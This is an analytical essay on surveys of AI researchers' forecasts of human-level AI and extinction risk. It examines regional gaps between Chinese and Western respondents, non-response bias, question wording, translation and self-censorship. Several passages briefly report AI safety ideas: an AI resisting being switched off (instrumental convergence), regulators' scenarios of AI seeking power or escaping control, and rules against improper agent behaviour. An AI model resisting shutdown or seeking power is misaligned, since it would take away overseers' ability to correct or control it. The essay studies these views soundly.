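Sorting researchers by first degree meant the 2016 survey team could compare people who replied with people who did not, because the team could look up degrees for both groups.

The disadvantage is that the groups mix people working in China with people who left. In the 2019 survey, at most 31% of the Asian graduates worked in Asia. If the same share applied to the 36 Chinese graduates who gave an HLMI date in 2016, at most about 11 of them worked in Asia, and perhaps fewer in China.

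The 28-year date for Chinese graduates could therefore have been the same whether those working in China expected HLMI much sooner or much later than their former classmates abroad. Suppose that 25 of the 36 worked abroad and 11 in China, and that each group's forecast followed an exponential curve. The combined date is 28 years if the group abroad reached a 50% chance after 37 years and the group in China after 16, but also if the group abroad reached it after 25 years and the group in China after 37.

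### Who replied

To check for non-response bias in 2016, Grace and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 people who had not replied. (They report 352 respondents elsewhere and do not explain the difference.)

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |
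| First degree not found | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |

These shares imply that about 20% of the Asian graduates replied, compared with about 24% of the North American graduates. The two Asian shares differ by 3.8 percentage points (p = 0.28), and a difference at least that large would often arise by chance. The shares may still differ in the whole population, because the 95% range for the difference runs from an Asian share about 10 points lower among respondents to one about 3 points higher.

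The comparison is less reassuring because the team could not find some people's degrees. Researchers in China may have been harder to trace, since Google Scholar was one of the team's sources and the Chinese government blocks Google's services. Without the untraced people, those who had studied in Asia made up 33.3% of respondents and 39.2% of non-respondents, a difference of 5.9 points (p ≈ 0.10). In the extreme case that every untraced person had studied in Asia, the difference would be 7.9 points and statistically significant.

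Respondents were also more junior than non-respondents and had on average 40% fewer citations. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which understates the citation gap. Both differences are statistically significant, but they probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's forecast.

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, so about 13% of them replied, compared with 15% overall. Grace and colleagues do not make clear whether "people in Asia" refers to where someone studied or worked. They give no reply rate for China or any other country, and no regional rates for 2022.

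Payment may partly explain the lower rate in Asia. The team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. But their payment service could not send rewards to some participants, and people in some countries could only choose to donate to charity. Grace and colleagues do not name those countries. If China was one of them, its researchers had less reason to reply.

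Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply in 2023. About 10% of them did, which was 69% of the average rate. Their views on risk were close to those of participants overall, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 58% of all participants. Among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field, the share was 48%.

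Asian researchers were somewhat less likely to reply in both years, and also in the 2019 follow-up with people who had taken part in 2016. If Asian graduates do expect HLMI sooner, their lower reply rates make the overall forecast dates slightly too late.

### What the checks cannot detect

Comparing backgrounds reveals a bias only if the people who replied had different backgrounds from those who didn't. The two groups could match on region, citations and seniority and still hold different opinions. For any survey average, the error from non-response is

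error = (1 − r) × (R − N),

where r is the reply rate, R is the average answer of the people who replied, and N is the average answer the others would have given. If R and N are equal, even a very low reply rate does no harm. If they differ, a lower rate passes more of the difference into the result. About 79% of it would have reached the 2016 averages, and 90% the 2024 averages. Nobody knows N.

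If the 20% of Asian graduates who replied in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, and the other 80% would have given it a 50% chance within 60, then on exponential curves the non-respondents would have given it a 29% chance within 30 years. The survey's 50% figure would be about 17 points too high, and the 50% date for all Asian graduates would be about 52 years away. If North American non-respondents agreed with North American respondents, the 44-year gap between Asian and North American graduates would really be 22 years, with no change in the table of backgrounds.

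If respondents' views differed from non-respondents', the most likely cause is interest in the subject. The 2023 invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but they linked to earlier rounds, where a curious recipient could have learned more. Grace and colleagues point out that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These figures make it unlikely that people with an agenda dominated the survey. They don't show whether respondents were more interested than non-respondents, because nobody asked the non-respondents.

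The risk answers are especially vulnerable to nonresponse bias. Respondents who had thought more about extinction from AI gave it a higher chance. If people interested in the topic were also more likely to reply, the survey overstated concern among researchers in general.

Of the people who started the survey, 73% finished it in 2022 and 95% in 2023. The analysts then removed up to 8% of the 2023 timeline answers, mostly because they were incomplete or inconsistent. Grace and colleagues do not report whether these losses were larger in some regions than in others.

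### How the mix of respondents moves the date

The overall date can change between two surveys even if nobody changes their mind, because the second survey may include more people from a group that expects HLMI early. Suppose there are only two groups, each with an exponential curve. Asian graduates reach a 50% chance after 30 years and everyone else after 74, which are the 2016 dates for Asian and North American graduates. If s is the share of Asian graduates, the overall curve is

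F(t) = s(1 − 2^(−t/30)) + (1 − s)(1 − 2^(−t/74)).

| Share of Asian graduates | Years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 30% | 55 |
| 32% | 54 |
| 39% | 51 |
| 50% | 46 |

Raising the share from 30% to 50% brings the date forward by about nine years, although every researcher gives the same answer as before.

The real change was smaller, from 32% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. In this example, that increase shortens the wait by about three years, but the actual wait fell by 21 years. The example also exaggerates the effect because it gives everyone outside Asia the late North American date.

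*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 13-year move between the 2022 and 2023 rounds as evidence that expert forecasts have shifted substantially toward the near term. Grace and colleagues published no regional shares for 2022, so the change in regional mix is unknown. In the example, however, the share of Asian graduates would have to rise from 32% to about 62% to bring the date forward by 13 years, which is implausible in 14 months.

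The four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 are not the explanation either. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months between respondents who had published at the two original conferences and those who had published only at the new venues. This objection therefore doesn't undermine the review's interpretation, although AI Impacts did not follow the same individuals from one round to the next.

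The lower reply rate in Asia also had little effect on the overall date. If the 84% figure applies to Asian graduates, they made up about 46% of the people invited in 2023 but 39% of the forecasts. Exponential curves that reach 50% at 18 years for Asian graduates and 29 years for everyone else match both the overall wait of 24 years and the 11-year gap reported for that round. On those curves, raising the Asian share from 39% to 46% brings the overall date forward by about one year.

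### Language researchers in 2022

The imbalance can be much larger when organizers recruit openly. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed the field of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), is the source of the finding that 36% of respondents thought an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible this century.

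The team wanted to survey everyone who had written at least two papers for venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in this group, about 5% of its members.

| Location | Share of respondents | Share of ACL members |
|---|---|---|
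| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| China | 3% | 9% |
| India | 1% | 5% |
| Japan | 0.8% | 5% |

People in China made up 9% of ACL members, and their share of the respondents was about a third of that. As Michael and colleagues acknowledge, ACL members are only a rough stand-in for the target group, so China's share of the field's active authors could have been higher or lower than 9%.

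The team recruited through the ACL mailing list, Slack channels, flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and personal emails to prolific authors. They also posted on WeChat to reach researchers in China. But 37% of respondents heard about the survey through Twitter, which the Chinese government blocks, and only 21% through the ACL email. Michael and colleagues suspect that Twitter and their personal networks largely explain the imbalance.

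The shortage of Chinese respondents can have had only a small effect on the 36%. If China's share of the sample had been 9% instead of 3%, the total would have been between 34%, with no respondent in China agreeing that a catastrophe was plausible, and 40%, with every respondent there agreeing.

The overrepresentation of Americans mattered more for some questions. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe and 51% overall. Reducing the American share of the sample from 58% to 35% would lower overall agreement from a narrow majority to about 46%.

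We can learn almost nothing from the survey about Chinese language researchers, who made up 3% of the 327 respondents, or about 10 people. Even if those 10 had been a random sample, the margin of error on any of their answers could have been about 30 percentage points either way.

### How precise a group of 36 can be

The 2016 regression by Grace and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the margin of error for the 28-year date for Chinese graduates.

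The standard error for the difference between the 68 Asian and 64 North American graduates was 0.21 on the regression's logarithmic scale. Ignoring the other factors in the regression, this equals σ√(1/68 + 1/64), where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' answers vary. That makes σ about 1.2. For a group of 36 people with the same spread, the standard error of the average is 1.2/√36, or 0.2. The 95% range extends 1.96 times this, or about 0.39, on either side. Converted back from logarithms, dividing or multiplying the date by about 1.5 gives the ends of the range.

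| First degree in | Respondents | Years to a 50% chance | Approximate 95% range | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 28 | 19 to 41 | 2035 to 2057 |
| United States | 53 | 76 | 55 to 105 | 2071 to 2121 |

The two ranges don't overlap, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The American date was 2.7 times as far away as the Chinese one, with a range of about 1.6 to 4.5.

The 2016 data are too sparse for finer comparisons. The forecasts of the 36 Chinese graduates and the 32 other Asian graduates would have had to differ by a factor of about 1.8 to be significantly different by the usual test. If only 11 of the Chinese graduates worked in China and their forecast was also 28 years, its uncertainty range would be about 14 to 57 years.

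If the answers of the roughly 270 to 330 Chinese graduates in the 2023 round varied as much as those in 2016, the 95% range for their forecast date would be only about 15% on either side. That range would still not account for non-response, and the group would still combine people working in China with those who had left.

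## Question wording, translation and candour

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who answered fixed-years questions gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, while those who answered fixed-probabilities questions gave it the same chance within 17. This 17-year difference is larger than the 11-year gap that Grace and colleagues report between Asian graduates and everyone else.

The headline date of 2047 therefore depends partly on the survey's design. With only fixed-probabilities questions it would have been 2040, and with only fixed-years questions 2057. In 2016, Grace and colleagues saw this kind of effect in every forecasting question and in their pilot studies. They found no clear guidance on which type of question gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

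The 2023 respondents also gave two less direct forecasts. Some estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level ability since they started working in it, and the analysts projected that rate forward. Others estimated when labor would be fully automated.

| Question in 2023 | Years |
|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 17 |
| Human-level ability in the respondent's own area, extrapolated | 19 |
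| HLMI, fixed years | 34 |
| Full automation of labor | 93 |

Zeng and Sun used yet another format, a list of dates to choose from. Nobody has tested how that format shifts answers, so a difference of a decade or two between their results and those of a foreign survey could come from the format alone.

### Whether both regions saw the same questions

Question wording alone could have produced the regional gap in 2023 if Asian graduates had mostly received the fixed-probabilities form and everyone else the fixed-years form. The fixed-years form gave a forecast wait twice as long as the fixed-probabilities form did, and other respondents' forecast wait was only about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as that of Asian graduates.

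The gap between Asian graduates' forecasts and everyone else's is very unlikely to come from differences in which form they received, because the survey team assigned the forms at random. The published HLMI forecasts come from 875 people with the fixed-probabilities form and 837 with the fixed-years form. Grace and colleagues do not publish the split by region, but chance would rarely make the share who received one form differ by more than about five percentage points between the 624 Asian graduates and the rest. An imbalance of that size would change the gap by about a year.

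The 2016 groups were smaller, so chance could have produced an imbalance of about 17 points between Asian and North American graduates in the question form they received. But the form affected answers less that year, and such an imbalance would have changed the ratio between the two groups' dates by only about 6%. The regression also adjusted for the form and still gave a ratio of 2.9.

### Three kinds of answer about risk

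The risk questions differ more from one another than the timeline questions do.

| Survey | What respondents did | What the question took for granted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Divided 100% among five outcomes | HLMI will exist | Median of 5% for "extremely bad"; 38% of people gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Gave a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Nothing about HLMI | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version; 41% to 51% gave at least 10% |
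| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | Answered yes or no on existential risk | Strong AI will exist | 68% yes |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | Ranked causes of human extinction | Humanity goes extinct somehow | AI last |

These results can't be converted into one another, because the surveys did not ask respondents for the lowest probability they would call a risk or the probability they gave to every other cause. Three hypothetical groups, whose members all agree with one another, show how much these missing figures matter.

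| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of extinction from nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Smallest chance they would call a risk | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share answering yes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AI's rank against nuclear war | Below | Above | Above |

Groups A and B have the same median but differ on everything else. Groups A and C both unanimously answer yes, although their probabilities differ by a factor of ten.

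The Chinese 68% is weak evidence about probabilities. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. If they had been asked a yes-or-no question and everyone at 5% or above had said yes, the result would have been 58%. A slightly lower cutoff would have produced 68%. Zeng and Sun's respondents could therefore have held the same views as the conference authors, or been far more or less worried if their cutoffs were different.

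Wording matters even when the format stays the same. In 2023 more people gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from a human failure to control AI (51%) than to extinction from AI advances in general (47%), although the first is only one way the second could happen. The four-point difference could be chance, but people may find a danger more believable when the question describes how it would happen. Limiting the question to the next 100 years lowered the share to 41%.

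Example figures can shift answers far more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who did not. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less affected because they are used to working with numbers, but they did not test this.

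### Dietterich's objection

Some researchers object that the AI Impacts questions presuppose the danger they are meant to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He points out that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also argues that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer careful analysis of each risk to a poll about how much to worry.

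Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Other critics point to AI Impacts' funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not claim that this question should displace others. In response to the charge of bias, she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

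Dietterich is right about the outcomes question, and the survey software made the problem worse. Respondents apparently could not skip the question, so someone who thought HLMI impossible had to divide 100% among its effects or abandon the survey. The answers are still meaningful as forecasts of what would happen if HLMI existed. Journalists who reported that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction often left out that condition.

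Assuming HLMI does not seem to have raised the answers, though. Fewer people gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance on the outcomes question, which assumed HLMI (38%), than on the three questions that did not (41% to 51%). The difference may instead support a broader form of his complaint, because the outcomes question listed two good results and a neutral one alongside the bad ones, while the other three mentioned only catastrophe.

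Respondents were not simply led by the questions. When AI Impacts asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

The objection also applies to Zeng and Sun, whose question about existential risk took the existence of strong AI for granted. In either survey, leading questions would distort the overall level of reported concern. They would distort a comparison between regions only if respondents from one region were more open to suggestion than those from another, and nobody has tested that.

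### The Chinese terms

AI Impacts publishes its questionnaires in English, and Grace and colleagues describe no version in another language. The respondents all publish in English, so they presumably understood the questions. Zeng and Sun do not say which language they used, but their questionnaire spread through WeChat in China, so it was almost certainly in Chinese. Corvino and Li translated American poll questions into Chinese themselves.

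The usual check on a survey translation is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the Chinese version back into English without seeing the original, and the team compares the two English texts. Neither Zeng and Sun nor Corvino and Li mention doing this. Corvino and Li tried to phrase each question so that a person would give the same answer in either language. They could not translate every term literally, and rendered "transformative AI" as 前沿人工智能, or "frontier AI". Transformative AI would change society as a whole and may never exist, while frontier AI usually means the most advanced systems of the day.

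强人工智能 is a literal translation of "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle used in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Some readers still associate the phrase with consciousness, and a respondent who did so might choose "never" while expecting machines to do all human work. This reading would push Chinese dates later than dates for HLMI.

通用人工智能 is the standard translation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but 通用 also means "general-purpose", which describes the models behind current chatbots. A respondent thinking of those systems would give an earlier date for AGI. Zeng and Sun defined the term as human-level intelligence, which removes the ambiguity for anyone who read the definition.

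生存风险 (existential risk) literally means "survival risk", which does not suggest the permanent disempowerment that AI Impacts included in its wording. In their English report, Zeng and Sun describe the question behind their 68.41% first as whether strong AI poses "existential risks to human" and later as whether it poses "a risk to human existence". If the Chinese question used the plainer wording, some people may have answered no because they expected humans to survive under machine control, and others may have answered yes because they expected strong AI to kill many people but not everyone.

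The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security. Liu and colleagues gave their 2021 article on the dangers of AGI an English title about "security risks", although most English-speaking researchers would call the problems they describe safety problems. The ambiguity matters for Corvino and Li's survey item stating that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation" between China and the United States. "Safely" would naturally be translated as 安全 here, so some of the 60.7% who disagreed may have been thinking of an arms race or cyberattacks rather than machines escaping control.

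### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use rating scales, whatever the question. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared 5,162 eleventh-grade students in four places. A bilingual team wrote the questionnaire in English, Chinese and Japanese at the same time, and the researchers counted how often each student chose the midpoint or an endpoint on 57 seven-point scales.

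| Students in | Average midpoint answers out of 57 | Average answers at either end |
|---|---|---|
| Sendai, Japan | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Taipei, Taiwan | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Canada | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| United States | 11.7 | 15.0 |

The Taipei students chose the midpoint on about 26% of the items and the American students on about 21%. To see whether such habits distorted comparisons, Chen and colleagues merged the seven points into three, and then dropped the midpoint. The habits had little effect on the comparison. Taipei and American students differed significantly on 47 of the 57 items with the original scale, 46 after the first change and 44 after the second.

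These were high school students in Taiwan three decades ago, not researchers from mainland China. Grouping them as "Asian" would also be risky. A study reported in Research Live's *Lost in translation?* found that response styles differed significantly between China and Japan, and many of the Asian graduates in the AI Impacts surveys are from India.

In a 2006 mail survey of 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that people gave more middle answers on English questionnaires and more extreme ones in their native language (the survey is listed in the references of her 2017 web post *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*). Chinese graduates may therefore have answered the AI Impacts survey more cautiously than they would have in Chinese.

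A preference for the midpoint cannot explain why so few of Corvino and Li's students worried about AI as a threat to humanity, since the share would still be below the American figures if every neutral student were counted as worried. The habit could matter more for timelines. A skeptic who believes that HLMI has a 1% chance of arriving within 10 years, 3% within 20 and 10% within 40, but moves each answer a fifth of the way toward 50%, would write 11%, 12% and 18%. Those answers would make the skeptic's timeline look shorter than it is.

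This cannot happen with fixed-probabilities questions, because the respondent enters years rather than percentages. If the habit explained the early dates given by Asian graduates, the regional gap should be much wider among people who answered fixed-years questions. Grace and colleagues do not report the gap by question type, but they have released their anonymized data, so other analysts could check if the files include region.

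Acquiescence, the tendency to agree, can bias answers to yes-or-no questions, and it may have affected Zeng and Sun's results. Between 68% and 77% of respondents said yes to each of five questions, which ranged from whether strong AI should be developed to whether it poses an existential risk. Such similar answers to hopeful and alarming questions would be expected if some people said yes to everything. But 37% of the sample would have had to do so for the remaining respondents to split evenly on existential risk. AI professionals were also more likely than humanities scholars to want strong AI developed and less likely than people in other fields to see an existential risk, so many respondents evidently distinguished between the questions.

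### Concealed opinion

Chinese respondents might also hide what they think. Political scientists have measured this with list experiments, in which they randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the national leader. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive one. The researchers then compare this figure with the share who agree when asked directly.

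Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four such experiments in an online survey in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang, in *Making the List*, cite a 2019 version of this research that found a hidden lack of confidence in the central government of 25 points, and another study that found 28. Nicholson and Huang's own estimates for trust in government ranged from 5 to 14 points.

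In June and November 2020, political scientists at the University of Southern California surveyed about 2,000 people in China each time, with quotas to match the census. In June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly. Based on the list experiments, the team estimated his support at 65% to 70%. They considered these figures an upper limit, because some people may fear online surveillance too much to answer a list experiment honestly.

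Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, found less cause for concern in many other authoritarian countries. They compared how often people skip questions about the regime with how often they skip harmless ones, and the gap in these countries was no larger than in democracies. A low skip rate is weaker evidence than a list experiment, since a frightened person can give the approved answer instead of skipping. The studies also disagree about who conceals most in China. Robinson and Tannenberg found more self-censorship among wealthy, urban and younger people, groups that would include many AI researchers, while Shen and Truex found signs of more among older people and the lower and middle classes.

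All of these experiments concern support for the regime, and everyone knows which answer the authorities want on that. The closest survey question is Corvino and Li's on whether the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 85% of students said it should. If that figure were inflated by 25 points, 60% would still be in favor, which is within the range of the American polls.

The question of whether AI threatens humanity has no approved answer as obvious as the one on regime support. The Chinese government promotes AI as a strategic technology, so a cautious respondent might understate the danger and overstate support for development. True concern would then be higher than the surveys suggest. If Corvino and Li's students concealed concern on the scale found for regime support, 25 points, the share who were worried would be 42% instead of 17%, close to YouGov's American figures of 43% to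 46%.

Self-censorship probably had little effect on the students' answers about extinction. They gave Corvino and Li their WeChat IDs to be paid, which weakened their anonymity. Yet they most often named surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, and surveillance involves the government far more directly than extinction does. The organizers sought no official approval and reported no interference, and the students they met struck them as relaxed about taking part.

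Zeng and Sun's respondents were anonymous, and hardly any of the honored experts seem to have skipped the question on existential risk. Some respondents wrote of "machine tyranny" and the destruction of humanity. Fear of the authorities, if it affected the 68% figure at all, most likely lowered it. The figure could also be too high, because Zeng is a well-known advocate of AI ethics and his team spread the questionnaire partly through its own WeChat contacts, some of whom may have shared his concerns or wanted to please him.

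Political fear is an even weaker explanation for the regional results of the AI Impacts surveys. Most of the Asian graduates in the similar 2019 survey worked outside Asia. A forecast date for HLMI is not obviously political, and hiding concern would not explain why Asian graduates gave a higher median risk of extinction than others. The most sensitive item for someone working in China was probably the scenario in which authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations, but Grace and colleagues published no regional results for it.

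## Explanations for the differences, and interviews from 2025 and 2026

Flaws in the surveys can explain part of the regional gap in predicted HLMI dates but do not easily explain all of it, so some of the gap probably reflects what researchers believed. Four explanations could account for real differences. Chinese people may be more optimistic about technology, or Chinese researchers may have encountered fewer arguments about AI catastrophe, trust the state to keep AI under control, or work too far behind the leading laboratories to see the danger.

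The survey results don't fit neatly with any of the four explanations. In 2016, Asian graduates expected HLMI 44 years earlier than North American graduates did, yet the two groups' forecasts for truck driving were only months apart. In 2023, Asian graduates gave a higher median chance of extinction from AI. The table compares these results with what we would expect from Asian graduates if each explanation were the main cause.

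| | HLMI dates | Truck-driving dates | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survey results** | Much earlier | Almost the same | Higher |
| Optimism about technology | Earlier | Earlier | Lower |
| Less exposure to arguments about catastrophe | No clear effect | No clear effect | Lower |
| Trust in the state | No clear effect | No clear effect | Lower |
| Distance from the frontier | Same or later | Same or later | Lower |

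None of the four explanations fits every column, and all of them predict the opposite of the survey result on extinction. They may better explain the views of people who live in China. Most of the Asian graduates in the 2019 survey worked outside Asia, but the 2024 students and the engineers who spoke to reporters in 2026 did not.

### Optimism about technology

The Chinese public is unusually hopeful about AI. Ipsos (2026) found that 77% of people in China expected wider use of AI to improve their economy, compared with 65% in India. In Australia, where 67% said AI made them nervous, more people expected economic harm than benefit. In a Gallup poll, 93% of Chinese respondents thought AI would mostly help their country, according to the Sinica podcast episode *Afra Wang on Liangzhu, China’s Vibe-Coding Capital* (2026).

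"Asian optimism" is too broad a label, since Ipsos found that people in Japan were both less excited and less nervous than others in the region. The label fits the 2016 sample fairly well, though, because 56 of the 68 Asian graduates with an HLMI forecast had studied in China or India.

Someone can expect AI to enrich the country and still think HLMI is a century away, and general optimism does not explain the matching dates for truck driving. Optimism fits Chinese researchers' answers on outcomes slightly better, since in 2023 they gave somewhat higher probabilities to good results from HLMI than other respondents did.

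Optimism explains the students' answers best, since they were about as hopeful as the Chinese public. It is less clear what Chinese respondents mean by a hopeful answer. The Sinica discussion raises the possibility that the 93% reflects acceptance, or fear of missing out, in a country where people can't protest against a new data center. Optimism has also risen elsewhere. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 9 percentage points in China, 12 in Germany and 10 in France, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

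### Familiarity with arguments about catastrophe

People who have never heard the argument that a capable AI might resist being switched off have less reason to worry about that possibility. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for this kind of pattern among 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

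Many respondents knew little about AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

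Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The link in the data is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

A few safety researchers may account for most of even this link between knowing the vocabulary and disagreeing that people overstate the risks. The published averages for this group are all multiples of one seventh, so it probably had seven members. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. From these figures, the correlation between being a safety researcher and holding that view is about −0.4. Safety researchers also know the vocabulary because of their job.

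The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, three of them warnings about AI or technology in general and one an ordinary news article, and then had them rate the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The passages took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment is a weak test of what years of exposure might do.

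Field gives no results by country, so the survey cannot show whether Chinese researchers know less about these arguments. Other evidence suggests that any such difference has shrunk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community viewed and discussed safety. A fixed cultural attitude would not easily explain such a fast change.

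By 2026, Western arguments about AI safety were reaching general readers in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources on four Western essays, including "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI development speeds out of control. The coverage was mostly credible and urgent, though it often avoided discussing competition with the United States and the Communist Party's control.

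Low exposure is therefore a better explanation for 2021 than for 2026. But in 2021, 68% of Zeng and Sun's respondents said that strong AI poses an existential risk, so people could hold that view without having read many of these essays.

### Trust in the state

Chinese policymakers generally see AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report published by CNA. They still take the risk of losing control seriously. The cyberspace regulator included loss of control in its AI safety framework in 2024, and a year later it added a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent and then seeks power. Rules from May 2026 require developers to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by AI agents, which are systems that carry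 out tasks with little supervision.

The government has also shown that it can hold companies back. In 2023 Chinese firms delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. Someone who saw this might reasonably call AI an existential risk and still want it developed, a combination of views that at least 46% of the 2021 sample held.

The other survey answers fit this explanation less well. About 61% of students in the 2024 survey disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, which would be surprising if they trusted Beijing to contain the technology on its own. Beijing has no authority over American laboratories, and a system that escaped from one of them could also harm China. None of the questionnaires included a question about how much respondents trusted regulators.

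The policies are evidence of officials' confidence, but some senior scientists sound much less sure. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua University professor and a founder of the AI field in China, said in a 2022 speech that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He had expected this only once machines approached human intelligence. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of three prominent scientists' writings, quotes the speech and notes that Zhang has some incentive to stress the problem because he is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

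### Why the gap appears for HLMI and not for trucks

A better explanation would account for why Asian graduates differed from other respondents on HLMI but agreed with them on trucks. The groups may differ in how readily they believe that machines can match humans at everything. In 2016, researchers from every region could judge the same tests of driverless trucks, but nobody could demonstrate HLMI, so forecasts of it depended much more on respondents' general views of machine intelligence.

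Experts differ widely in how readily they believe in human-level machines. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. If Asian graduates believe in human-level machines more readily than other researchers, they would give earlier dates for HLMI but similar dates for AI truck driving. They might also take the dangers more seriously, which would fit their higher median estimate of the chance of extinction.

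Their 2016 forecasts for the job of AI researcher count against this idea. Researchers in both regions put its automation more than a century away, and their dates differed little, although a stronger belief in machine intelligence should have made the Asian date much earlier. Few researchers answered that question, so the result may be partly noise. In 2021 about three quarters of Chinese AI professionals thought strong AI achievable, much the same as the share of fellows of the American AI society who had given a date for superintelligence in 2016. That comparison doesn't show that people in China are readier to believe in machine intelligence either. The idea fits more of the results than the four common explanations do, but nobody has asked the researchers why they chose their dates.

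Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, concluded in a 2015 article that nothing fundamental prevents machines from matching or surpassing the human brain, because engineers could approximate the brain physically or in simulation. According to Logogram, he has kept his estimate for AGI at around 2045 since then. In 2024 he expected that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can, and far faster.

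Huang's date is almost the same as the 2044 that the Chinese graduates gave in 2016, when the international forecast was 2061. By December 2024 the international forecast was 2042, slightly earlier than his. He is one person, and his agreement with the 36 graduates could easily be a coincidence, but he is an example of a Chinese scientist who kept an early date while the rest of the field moved to an even earlier one.

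### What senior scientists have written about risk

Huang is both hopeful and worried about advanced AI. In the 2015 article he wondered whether people would meet "angels or devils". He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but said in a later interview that the right response to danger is to speed up defenses, arguing that nobody should dull a spear for being too sharp when they could build a stronger shield. He has also called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, though he doubts this is realistic.

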